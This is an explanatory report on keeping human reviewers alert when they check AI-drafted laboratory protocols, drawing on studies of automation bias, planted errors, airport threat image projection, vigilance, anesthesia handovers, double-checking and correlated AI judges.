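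These techniques improved the overall quality of the answers but did not significantly reduce the harm from invented facts. Some participants wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text after it, even where the two conflicted. The laboratory equivalent is a protocol with "anneal at 55 °C" in the reviewer's note and 68 °C in the cycling program, which leaves it unclear which temperature the student at the bench will use.

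A more practical approach is to decide only a few things in advance. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, a 2026 post by a practitioner, suggests that a software reviewer inspect the proposed change and note a likely verdict, the main risk or an open question before opening the AI's recommendation. The practitioner found that this order took little effort to introduce in one real review process, but gives no figures on whether reviewers caught more errors.

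In protocol review, the draft is the AI's answer, so the reviewer has to write the note from the request alone. For the PCR with 24 samples, they could list the number of samples, the controls, and the three conditions most likely to ruin the run. They would then open the draft and fill in the last column.

| Item | Reviewer's note, before opening the draft | What the draft contains |
|---|---|---|
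| Number of samples | 24 | 24 in the sample list, 20 in the recipe table |
| Controls | One no-template control, so 25 tubes | None |
| Condition 1: annealing temperature | 55 °C, because the primers melt at 60 °C | 68 °C |
| Condition 2: total master mix | 25 × 20 µL, plus 10% = 550 µL | 400 µL |
| Condition 3: template in each tube | 5 µL | 5 µL |

All three faults appear as mismatches. Catching the missing control is most valuable, because nothing in the draft would have drawn attention to it. A reviewer who has committed to an annealing temperature of 55 °C will also find it harder to assume the AI had a reason for 68 °C.

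The example makes the form look more effective than it is, because the faults are in the places where the form directs the reviewer to look. The form would not reveal primers for the wrong gene or an enzyme that the laboratory doesn't have, so the reviewer still needs to read the whole draft. The form is useful mainly because it gives the reviewer something independent to compare the draft with, as the control boards did for the nuclear operators at Beznau.

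If the reviewer's value differs from the protocol's, the reviewer should check the data sheet before correcting anything, because the reviewer's value may be wrong. Deciding first can also make good advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, cites research in which diagnostic suggestions made doctors significantly more accurate when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. Similarly, a scientist who has just written down the wrong temperature could dismiss the correct one in the protocol. Someone new to a method may therefore learn more by reading a trusted protocol first and filling in the form from that.

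### Time, habit and empty ticks

Suppose the form takes three minutes and the reviewer completes it for each of 200 drafts, 4 of which contain a serious error. The total cost is 10 hours. If every failure wastes a four-hour afternoon of PCR, the form has to prevent 2.5 failures to pay for itself:

10 hours / 4 hours = 2.5 failures

That is most of the faulty drafts in the batch, and an attentive reviewer would have caught some of them anyway. If each failure instead wastes a 40-hour week of cell culture, the form only has to prevent one failure in every 800 drafts to be worthwhile. A laboratory would do better to use the form for long or expensive experiments and for methods that are new to the reviewer, but not for a PCR that someone can repeat the next day.

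Using the form less often should also help keep it effective, because people learn to clear prompts that appear every time without thinking. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that people give language models in decision-making, notes that some studies found forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. The experiments described here can't show how quickly reviewers would start clearing the form without thinking, because neither tested daily use over months. Participants took about 15 minutes in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment and about an hour in Ghosh and colleagues'.

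Checklists are particularly easy to complete without thinking. A reviewer can tick "controls checked" without opening the plate layout. The item "Write the position of the no-template control" is harder to fake, and a reviewer of the faulty draft would find no position to write. If the item is "total master mix", the reviewer can copy "400 µL" from the recipe table, but if it is "master mix needed for every tube in the sample list", the reviewer has to count tubes. Items whose answers change with each experiment also make it harder to reuse last week's form.

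Completing a checklist may also make a reviewer too quick to approve, even when the reviewer is an AI model. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had a model check 30 pairs of computer functions, each with a flawed version and a repaired one. The flaws were security flaws. The model judged 10 pairs correctly without help and 11 with facts from an analysis program. When the same facts were presented as a checklist, it judged only 5 or 6 pairs correctly, because it declared more functions safe after working through the items. In a later test on 300 new pairs, Liu and Gao had the model check each of the program's claims separately, then showed it the claims that had failed. This raised its accuracy by 12 percentage points when the program had given false assurances. A second model gained only half as much, and its gain was not statistically significant.

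The test used an AI model rather than a tired scientist, and 30 pairs is a small sample, but a person could easily make the same mistake and stop reviewing once they finish the checklist. Putting the checklist before the full reading and the approve button after it would make that less likely. It would also help if software compared the reviewer's numbers with the draft's and showed the mismatches, since a reviewer in a hurry may read their own 550 µL and the draft's 400 µL without noticing the difference.

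## Do planted errors and practice with failures keep reviewers alert?

People check an automated system more carefully once they have seen it fail. Good drafting systems seldom fail, so a laboratory may have to plant errors itself, either in practice drafts for trainees or in the real drafts that reviewers check every week.

Experiments with a simulated process plant support practice with failures during training, at least over a few hours. Airports have long planted errors in live work by showing security officers fake bombs and guns in X-ray images of passengers' bags. The fakes are meant to keep officers alert and to measure how well they search, but there is much better evidence that they measure performance than that they keep officers alert. There seems to be no published trial of either method with laboratory protocols.

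### Practice with an aid that fails

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system runs by itself until a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. Participants can check the diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each stays visible for only 10 seconds, so the researchers could measure how much each person checked.

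Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, gave 24 engineering students this task. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter made sure these students knew about both misses. In the main session, the aid worked correctly for nine faults, missed the 10th and 13th, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

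| What happened in the main session | Students who were only warned | Students who had also seen the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone was nearly useless, as Parasuraman and Manzey's review would suggest. But the students who had only been warned learned almost as much from a single missed fault as the others had learned from the training, since the two groups did about equally well by the second miss.

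Students who had seen the aid miss faults during training were no less likely than the others to accept a wrong diagnosis. They looked at the system more often while the aid reported no faults, with about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14. But once the aid had reported a fault, they checked its diagnosis no more thoroughly than the others did. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students encountered wrong diagnoses during training. Those students checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they did not look at the system more often while the aid reported no faults.

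The two experiments had only about a dozen people per group, but their results are consistent with each other. People seem to learn which function of a system is unreliable and go on trusting the rest, which is sensible if the rest is reliable. During training, reviewers therefore need to see every kind of failure they are supposed to catch.

| Failure to include in training | Example | What the trainee practices |
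|---|---|---|
| The checking software marks nothing | A culture medium has 10% serum in the materials list and 1% in the recipe | Reading unmarked steps |
| The checking software proposes a wrong repair | The draft correctly dilutes 50 mL of 10× buffer to 500 mL, and the software changes 50 mL to 5 mL | Checking a repair before accepting it |
| The draft contains a plausible wrong value | The annealing temperature is 68 °C for primers that melt at 60 °C | Looking up the primer data |
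| The draft omits something that no later step needs | A PCR has no no-template control | Comparing the draft with their own list of controls |

A trainee who practices only on the first kind may become good at searching unmarked text and still accept the diluted buffer.

### How long does the lesson last?

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used the same task to track trust and checking over a longer session. For half of the 88 engineering students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first fault. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The researchers counted how many students followed that last diagnosis.

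| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even as their trust returned, they kept checking more than students who had not seen a failure, looking at 97.4% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis compared with 92.0%. Manzey and colleagues conclude that the effect on behavior outlasts the effect on trust.

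The table gives some reason for doubt, because nearly all of the benefit is in the first row and the groups differ by one person after 20 correct diagnoses. The numbers are too small to tell whether the protection was fading. Those 20 diagnoses also took only two hours, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months or years in real work. In a laboratory that reviews 20 protocols a week, trust might recover within a week or two if it depends on the number of good drafts, but it could recover much sooner or later if it depends on elapsed time.

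Far fewer students followed the wrong diagnosis in this experiment than in the smaller one, where about three-quarters did. Better preparation may be one reason. In *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the 88-student experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report that the students first had to pass a test of finding and managing faults without the aid. A new reviewer might likewise benefit from writing a few protocols before reviewing any.

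Some students also checked the readings without noticing what they showed. Of the 11 who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it, and four of those five could not correctly recall what the readings had shown. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, when it had been much too low. In another experiment that Manzey and colleagues report, students who caught a wrong diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it moved on at their normal pace.

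A log of the files a reviewer opened can't prove that the reviewer took in the primer data. A planted error is a better test, because the reviewer has to notice the mismatch to catch it.

### Adding artificial signals to live work

Researchers have studied planted signals in inspection work since at least 1964, when the psychologist Robert Wilkinson published *Artificial "signals" as an aid to an inspection task*. Planting signals makes targets less rare, which is meant to counter the low-prevalence effect.

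Prakash (2000), in *Experimental analysis of artificial signal type and performance feedback delivery schedule*, tested artificial signals with 82 students in a two-hour monitoring task. Real signals made up 2% of events, and artificial signals made up 8%. Students detected more real signals when the artificial ones looked identical to them than when they looked distinctly different. Prakash concluded that close resemblance and immediate feedback can both help. This is a master's thesis about simple signals, but a laboratory could arrange similar proportions.

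Planted errors need to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who can tell the difference will learn to look for the planted ones. If every planted error is a misplaced decimal point, the reviewer may get better at catching those without getting better at noticing a missing control.

Diaz and Hancock note in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance* that telling people how they did improves performance in vigilance tasks, though it is unclear why. But Caruso and colleagues suggest that constant confirmation that nothing is wrong may make people more reluctant to object. Telling reviewers about each planted error they catch or miss should therefore be safer than congratulating them on every sound draft they approve.

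### Fake bombs in real baggage

Airports call their version threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real bag. If the officer presses a button to report a threat, the machine immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the officer has to inspect the bag again without the fake image.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analyzes four years of records from a European airport. The X-ray machines had shown 728 officers about 1.2 million fake threats, in 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared each officer's score at spotting the fakes with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their baggage.

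Officers who caught more fakes also caught more real items. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in an officer's score. But officers found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for fakes. A laboratory should expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of real errors than of planted errors, unless it makes the planted ones unusually hard to spot.

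These figures support using fakes to measure officers' performance, but they don't show that fakes make officers better at finding real threats. Buser and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without fakes.

An individual's score also takes a long time to become trustworthy. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people rather than chance. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 fakes per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. A reliability of at least 0.8 is needed for decisions with consequences for a person, and reaching it took an average of 214 fakes.

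The measure became less useful over the four years. In the first six months, 93 fakes were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but in the last six months it took 189. By then, most officers were catching nearly all the fakes, so good and poor performers differed less. The officers may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport was replacing as few as 10% of them a year.

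Some planted threats also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 X-ray images with planted threats. The officers judged that 34% contained a visual fault or an unrealistic scenario, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying in plain view on a small purse. They saw these problems in 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

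Unrealistic images distorted scores only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other officers search the same images. Weapons at an odd angle to the objects around them were easier to find, but weapons that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimate that correcting the odd angles would raise the airport's overall miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. They recommend projecting fakes onto moderately complex bags, where faults are rarer. Similarly, a planted error is probably harder to recognize as planted in a long cell-culture protocol than in a five-line buffer recipe.

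### A program for 20 protocols a week

Suppose a laboratory reviews 20 AI-written protocols a week, and 2% contain a serious error. Reviewers then meet a real error about once every two and a half weeks:

20 × 0.02 = 0.4 real errors a week

Adding one planted error a week raises the share of faulty drafts to about 7%:

(0.4 + 1) / 20 = 0.07

The signal detection model used earlier for 200 protocols gives a rough prediction of what this could achieve for the same reviewer, who has a *d′* of 2 and wants to make as few mistakes as possible. When 7% of drafts are faulty, sound ones outnumber them by 93 to 7, so the best threshold is

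1 + ln(93 / 7) / 2 ≈ 2.29

instead of 2.95. Over 50 weeks, the laboratory would review 1,000 drafts, 20 of them with real errors.

| Over 50 weeks | No planted errors | One planted error a week |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors caught, out of 20 | 3.4 (17%) | 7.7 (38%) |
| Sound drafts questioned | About 2 | About 10 |

The reviewer catches more than twice as many real errors, but only because they are more willing to object. They are no better at telling good drafts from bad. The gain would disappear if they could recognize the planted errors, because real errors would then seem as rare as before.

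Whether planted errors are worth the staff time depends on how much work each missed error would waste. If writing, inserting and discussing a planted error takes 45 minutes, 50 of them take 37.5 hours, and the extra false alarms add about two hours, for a total of about 40. Catching 4.3 extra errors saves about 17 hours if each would have wasted a four-hour PCR afternoon, and about 170 hours if each would have wasted a 40-hour week of cell culture. A laboratory that mostly runs PCRs would do better to use planted errors only in training.

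### What 50 planted errors can measure

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of the 50 plants, a detection rate of 80%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. That is good enough to tell a laboratory whether its review is working at all. It isn't good enough to compare this year's 80% with last year's 75%.

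Results for individual reviewers are much less precise. If four people share the reviewing equally, each sees 12 or 13 planted errors a year, and the margin of error for each is about 22 points. A reviewer who saw one planted error a week would need about four years to see enough to meet the airport's standard for decisions with consequences. Results for each type of error are also imprecise. With ten planted errors of each of five types, a lab could tell if reviewers nearly always missed absent controls, but not if they were slightly worse at finding wrong temperatures.

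The plants can also help to estimate how many real errors get through. If reviewers caught 16 real errors in the year and 80% of the plants, the drafts probably contained about 20 real errors:

16 / 0.8 = 20

About four real errors would have reached the bench. The margin of error on the detection rate alone means the number could be anywhere from two to seven. If the planted errors were easier to catch than real ones, as the fakes at the airport were, more than four probably got through.

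### Making the errors realistic and keeping them off the bench

The best source of planted errors is the laboratory's own past errors that reviewers caught late or missed. Someone can adapt an old error to a new draft by changing the quantities and reagents, then retire it after use so that reviewers don't learn to recognize it. The planted errors should cover all four rows of the training table above, because the Berlin students became careful only about the kind of failure they had experienced.

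If the laboratory uses checking software, adding planted errors before the software check will test the software and the reviewer together. The software will flag many of these errors, so they reveal little about whether anyone reads the steps it leaves unmarked. To test that, the laboratory should use planted errors that the software has already failed to flag.

A planted error must never reach an experiment. It is safest to plant the error in a copy and lock the original. When the reviewer approves or rejects the copy, the software reveals the planted error and withdraws the copy. The reviewer then has to check the original, which may contain a real error, just as airport officers inspect a bag again after the software removes a planted threat image. The robot or printer should accept only files that come from the locked original.

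No such system is perfect, so the choice of planted errors matters too. An error that would waste an afternoon if someone carried it out is acceptable, but one that would lead someone to mix incompatible chemicals is not, however well it tests reviewers. Urgent protocols are also poor places to plant errors, because someone in a hurry may work from a printed copy.

### What to tell staff, and how people might game it

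Reviewers should know that the program exists. The airport's officers knew that fakes were used to measure their performance, and their scores still predicted how they did in covert tests. Telling reviewers is unlikely to spoil the effect, since the Berlin students who had only heard that the aid could fail hardly acted on it. If the tests were secret, a reviewer who discovered one could start to suspect that every odd draft was a trick, or feel that colleagues were trying to catch them out.

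American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports similar advice for banks from the consultant Leigh Coney, who suggests occasionally planting errors in AI output, tracking whether reviewers catch them, and sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. Reviewers could also rate their confidence before and after checking, since high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. The advice is sensible, but the article reports no test of it. Anonymous results suit a laboratory particularly well, because its figures for individuals are too uncertain to justify rewarding or punishing anyone.

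If there were exactly one planted error a week, a reviewer who found it on Tuesday would know that the week's remaining drafts had no others. Giving each draft an independent 5% chance of a planted error keeps the average at one a week but makes the number unpredictable. About 36% of weeks would have none, 38% would have one, and 26% would have two or more.

A reviewer can also raise their detection rate by objecting to everything. The airport's data could not reveal this because the system did not record false alarms in a usable form. Publishing the share of sound steps that reviewers question, along with the share of planted errors they catch, would expose this tactic.

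The feedback can mislead people. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who only ever see fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the machine reports that it contains no fake. Similarly, a reviewer might question an annealing temperature of 68 °C, learn that it was not a planted error, and drop the objection. The software should therefore reveal whether an error was planted only after the reviewer has checked the primer data and decided what the temperature should be.

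### Do any rules require reviewers to prove they are alert?

Airport security has the clearest rule. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that under EU regulation, officers at many airports must take remedial training if their detection rate for fakes falls below a minimum, and can return to screening only after passing an X-ray interpretation test. The rule relies on more frequent fakes than any laboratory could provide. Officers at the airport Buser and colleagues studied saw an average of 345 every six months.

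The nearest equivalent for laboratory work is Annex 22, a proposed AI addition to the EU's guidance on good manufacturing practice. The European Commission opened a public consultation on it on July 7, 2025, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. That version would have kept large language models out of critical manufacturing uses. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that many respondents supported such models, and that the European Medicines Agency was reassessing the restriction and had scheduled a workshop for June 30 and July 1, 2026.

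Annex 22 was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), updated on October 19, presents its checklist as preparation, not as adopted requirements. The agency aimed to send a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of the year, according to the software company Scilife, but no adoption date was confirmed. Any duties the annex places on people who check AI output could still change.

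Annex 22 covers the manufacture of human medicines and their active substances, so it won't apply to most research laboratories, such as a university group using an AI-written protocol to passage cells. It could well apply to a company that uses such a protocol while making a batch for patients, and that company should follow the final text before designing its own planted-error program.

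## How much should one reviewer check, for how long, and with whom?

A better display or a planted error does little to help a reviewer who has no time to read. Laboratories decide when people review drafts, how many each person reviews, and whether anyone else reads them, and they can change all of this without new software. Most of the evidence comes from flight simulators and operating rooms, so applying it to protocols takes some guesswork.

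### Reviewing alongside other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experiments to show that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the system's reliability stayed either high or low throughout, while for others it switched between high and low every 10 minutes.

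After about 20 minutes, participants whose system's reliability never varied caught far fewer of its failures than the others. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference.

For a scientist who approves drafts while a centrifuge runs, the easiest remedy is to set aside separate time for reviewing, away from the bench and with no timer running. The sessions studied lasted only half an hour, so this may not keep someone alert all day.

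A drafting system that produces good protocols week after week also resembles the steady automation in the experiment, but its reliability may change suddenly when its maker updates the model. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) suggests that busy people may stop tracking automation's reliability and fall back on their earlier opinion of it. This is a conjecture, because the participants had only one task. If it is right, busier reviewers may be slower to notice that a new version has started leaving out controls. After an update, a laboratory could set aside time to check a batch of drafts closely.

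### Writing some protocols without the AI

Briefly handing a task back to people can improve their monitoring afterwards. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used a similar simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel while automation handled the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for 10 minutes, and in another group only those who had been monitoring poorly did. Everyone else left the gauges to the automation throughout.

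All participants were bad at catching the automation's failures for the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did the task manually for 10 minutes caught significantly more failures afterward. A later paper, *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, treats the benefit of returning control as well established.

In protocol review, handing the task back would mean having the reviewer write a protocol from scratch. If four people share 20 requests a week, each could write one protocol a month before seeing the AI's version. This would give them some practice, and comparing the two versions would show them where the AI tends to differ from them.

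If writing takes an hour longer than reviewing, this practice adds four hours a month to the laboratory's work. At the 2% error rate used earlier, about 1.6 of the month's 80 drafts contain a serious error. To save as much time as it takes, the practice would have to prevent one failed PCR afternoon every month, which is a lot to expect, or one lost 40-hour week of cell culture every ten months, which is more realistic.

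The experiment followed people for only 40 minutes after they gave the gauges back, so writing a protocol may not help someone review a draft weeks later. A better reason to write protocols occasionally is Bainbridge's point that people lose skills they don't use.

The 1996 experiment also tested giving the extra practice only to people who need it. This worked in the experiment, but a laboratory would have to identify those people from 12 or 13 planted errors per person a year, which is far too few. A rota is fairer and probably no less effective.

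### How long can someone check before missing more?

There seems to be no good figure for how quickly people get worse at checking documents. The half-hour figure from Mackworth's clock and the 20-minute figure from the flight simulator both come from people watching for events. The limit for protocols is probably longer, but how much longer is unknown.

The Berlin psychologists' life-support simulation was closer to document checking, because participants had to compare a computer's diagnosis with a set of readings. In 2011, the psychologists reported an experiment on exhaustion in which 32 engineering students worked one session by day and another from 4 to 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The computer gave its first wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, which was by day for half of the students and at night for the other half.

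| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before acting on a diagnosis | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of the necessary readings that students checked | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The exhausted students were more careful, probably because they knew they were tired and compensated. Compensating took more effort, by their own report, and slowed their responses to a side task. Students with the most automated version of the aid also had more trouble at night when they had to go back to working without it.

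The result makes fatigue a less convincing explanation for complacency, since the rested students were the ones who trusted the aid too much. But it doesn't justify reviewing protocols at 4 a.m. The students did it only once, were paid €150, and had been warned that the aid could be wrong. Someone in the third month of a heavy schedule may not feel tired enough to compensate.

The rested students also provide a hint about time on task. The seven who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked less and less as the session went on. When that diagnosis came, more than two and a half hours in, they opened only 61.5% of the readings they needed. The other nine kept checking and opened all of them. Evidently only some people check less as a morning goes on, so one time limit for everybody is hard to defend.

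A laboratory still has to choose a review schedule. If each draft takes 12 minutes to review, 20 drafts a week take four hours, or 48 minutes each working day. Spreading the reviews across the week adds no reviewing time and avoids leaving all 20 until Friday afternoon. At 100 drafts a week, reviewing takes 20 hours, and changing the timetable won't solve the workload problem.

Planted errors could eventually supply the missing figure if the software records when in a session each one appears. One laboratory would need a lot of patience, though. With 50 planted errors a year, half of them early in a session and half late, and a detection rate of about 80%, the margin of error on the difference is

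1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 25) ≈ 0.22

or 22 percentage points. Ten laboratories that pooled their results would get this down to 7 points, enough to reveal a large drop.

### How many people or rooms can one expert supervise?

Senior scientists often supervise several students or technicians who read protocols, instead of reading every one themselves. Similarly, a senior anesthesiologist covers several operating rooms, each with its own anesthetist.

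Such a supervisor can miss nearly all the alarms. *An exploratory clinical evaluation of a head-worn display based multiple-patient monitoring application* (Schlosser, Grundgeiger and colleagues, 2019) studied eight anesthesiologists who each supervised six operating rooms. They worked for three hours with a small screen in front of one eye that showed vital signs and alarms from all six rooms, and for three hours without it. Six of them also pressed a button whenever they noticed an alarm. There were about 40 alarms in a typical three-hour period, and the supervisors noticed 66.7% of them with the display and 7.1% without it.

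The 7.1% mostly reflects where the supervisors were, since someone helping in one room can't see a monitor in another, however alert they are. The display put the information in front of them, but it also tended to distract them during demanding procedures. It didn't help them notice alarms faster, according to Elrose, Hill and colleagues (2021) in *The Use of Head-Worn Displays for Vital Sign Monitoring*, a review of 15 studies. They found mixed evidence for such displays, and none of the studies measured whether patients did better.

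*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022) did measure patient outcomes, though without any special display. It analyzed 578,815 major operations at 23 US hospitals, matched so that the patients, operations and hospitals were similar. When the anesthesiologist covered between one and two operations at a time, 5.06% of patients died or had a major complication within 30 days. The rate was 5.25% with two to three operations and 5.75% with three to four.

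The difference between the first and last groups is 0.69 percentage points, or about one more patient harmed in every 145. That matters a lot across a hospital system, but it is small compared with the number of alarms that supervisors miss. The anesthetist who stayed in the room probably did the most to protect patients. Matching can't remove every difference between the groups, so part of the increase may have another cause.

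A supervisor of six students can safely miss most of what happens in the lab if each student understands the protocol they are using. But if the students approve AI drafts that they couldn't have written, or if software sends the protocol straight to a robot, nobody who understands the protocol is overseeing the work. The supervisor should then cover fewer projects or read the important protocols personally.

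### Do breaks and fresh eyes help?

Anesthetists relieve one another during long operations, and the newcomer sometimes sees what the first person missed. According to *Summary Table of Intraoperative Handoff Studies*, in 1982 Cooper and colleagues reviewed 1,089 reports of preventable errors and failures in anesthesia. An anesthetist discovered and corrected an error around the time of a changeover in 28 incidents, while the changeover was linked to causing an error in 10.

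Relief uncovered 28 incidents and caused ten, but these are only the incidents that people remembered and reported, and nobody knows how many changeovers did neither. Preliminary figures from a second hospital, in an earlier study of such mishaps, were less favorable, with relief causing as many incidents as it uncovered. In Cooper and Kamdar's *Tacit Handover, Overt Mishap* (2010), Cooper recalls that anesthetists at the time were expected to stay for the whole operation, and that the long unbroken hours caused fatigue and errors.

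Later researchers used hospital databases, and most found that permanent handovers were associated with worse outcomes. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, pooled 14 studies and estimated that the risk of death or serious complications was 44% higher after a handover. One of the largest studies, by Jones and colleagues, covered 313,066 patients. Its figures imply one extra patient harmed for every 15 handovers, according to *Enhancing Physician Satisfaction and Patient Safety Through an Artificial Intelligence–Driven Scheduling System*.

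Thirteen of the 14 studies looked back at records, and long, difficult operations are the most likely to run past the end of a shift. The researchers adjusted for this as well as they could. The fourteenth, a German trial, randomly assigned 1,772 patients to have a handover or not and found no increase in harm. The odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.10), which is compatible with a small increase in harm but not with one near 44%. The trial deserves more weight than the other 13 studies on whether handovers cause harm.

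Short breaks look better than handovers. In a study of 140,754 operations included by Zou and colleagues, the odds of death or a major complication were about 7% lower when the anesthetist had a break. During a break, the anesthetist rests and a second person looks at the case, so it's unclear which one helped, if either did.

The quality of the handover probably matters too. *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care* describes handovers at the Cleveland Clinic, where another of the large studies took place, as having no formal script and normally no checklist. Cooper and Kamdar recount a case in which a patient's spinal drain had stretched when a doctor pulled on it, so the team planned to remove it under general anesthesia. That evening a newly arrived anesthesiologist offered to take the case, and the head anesthesiologist just said yes. The new anesthesiologist didn't read the chart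 and pulled the drain while the patient was awake. It broke off inside him, and a surgeon had to remove the rest.

She had fresh eyes and the relevant experience but lacked one fact. A scientist who takes over a colleague's draft could likewise not know that the laboratory keeps a primer stock at double strength. Cooper and Kamdar advise the newcomer to ask whether there is anything unusual about the case. For a protocol, the answer should include the original request and any local facts that aren't in the draft.

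### What does a second reader add?

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second catches 60% of whatever the first missed, and together they find

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84

or 84%. If the second reader finds only 30% of what the first missed, the total is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72

or 72%. For the same amount of reading, the second person adds 12 errors in every 100 instead of 24.

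Two readers can easily end up at the lower figure even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reader catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each reader catches 30%. Each reader still catches 60% overall. Together they catch 99% of the easy errors and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. The second reader finds only 37.5% of the errors the first missed, because most of those are hard.

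Whether a reviewer catches an error depends largely on what the reviewer knows. In the earlier formula, *k* × *a*, suppose attention (*a*) is 0.7 for everyone, and the knowledge score (*k*) is 0.42 for a newcomer to the method and 0.95 for a specialist who knows everything the newcomer knows. If lapses of attention are unrelated, two reviewers with the same knowledge together notice 1 − 0.3², or 91%, of the errors they could recognize.

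| Who reads the draft | Errors found, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One newcomer | 29 |
| Two newcomers with the same gaps | 38 |
| One specialist | 67 |
| A specialist and a newcomer | 75 |
| Two specialists with the same gaps | 86 |

One specialist finds far more errors than two newcomers, so a laboratory reviewing an unfamiliar method should find a specialist before adding a second reviewer. A second reviewer helps more when the method is familiar, because most misses then come from inattention, and two people seldom lose concentration at the same line.

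That assumes each person reads as carefully as they would alone. Someone who knows that a colleague will also check the draft may read less carefully. If both specialists' attention fell from 0.7 to 0.45, the pair would find about 66 errors in 100, no more than one of them would find alone.

Hospitals have tried double-checking on a large scale, with disappointing results. Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses give about 5,000 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The rules required two nurses to check most of the doses, and they usually did. But only about 1% of the required checks were independent; in nearly all the others, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's conclusion. Required double-checks had no significant association with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose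 to double-check a dose that didn't require it, perhaps because the nurses had a particular reason to look.

So the second reader of a protocol should get the request, the local facts and a clean draft, but not the first reader's comments or signature. The two can compare comments afterwards. This is less convenient than passing along a marked-up copy, which is presumably why so few of the nurses checked independently.

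When one person reviews an AI-drafted protocol, that reviewer is the only person who has thought about it, though laboratories may regard them as the second pair of eyes. When a scientist wrote the protocol and a colleague read it, two people had thought about it. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out a similar gap in publishing, where every system relies on authors having checked their own work before anyone else sees it, and nobody has done so when an AI produces more than its user can review.

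### Can AI models serve as the extra readers?

A laboratory could add nine AI readers for less than the cost of one more scientist. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how useful such a group is. Nine models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct.

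Kohli calculated the correlation between each pair of models' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where *n* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

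Adding more similar models can't raise the result above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The first five models supplied 90% of what all nine did.

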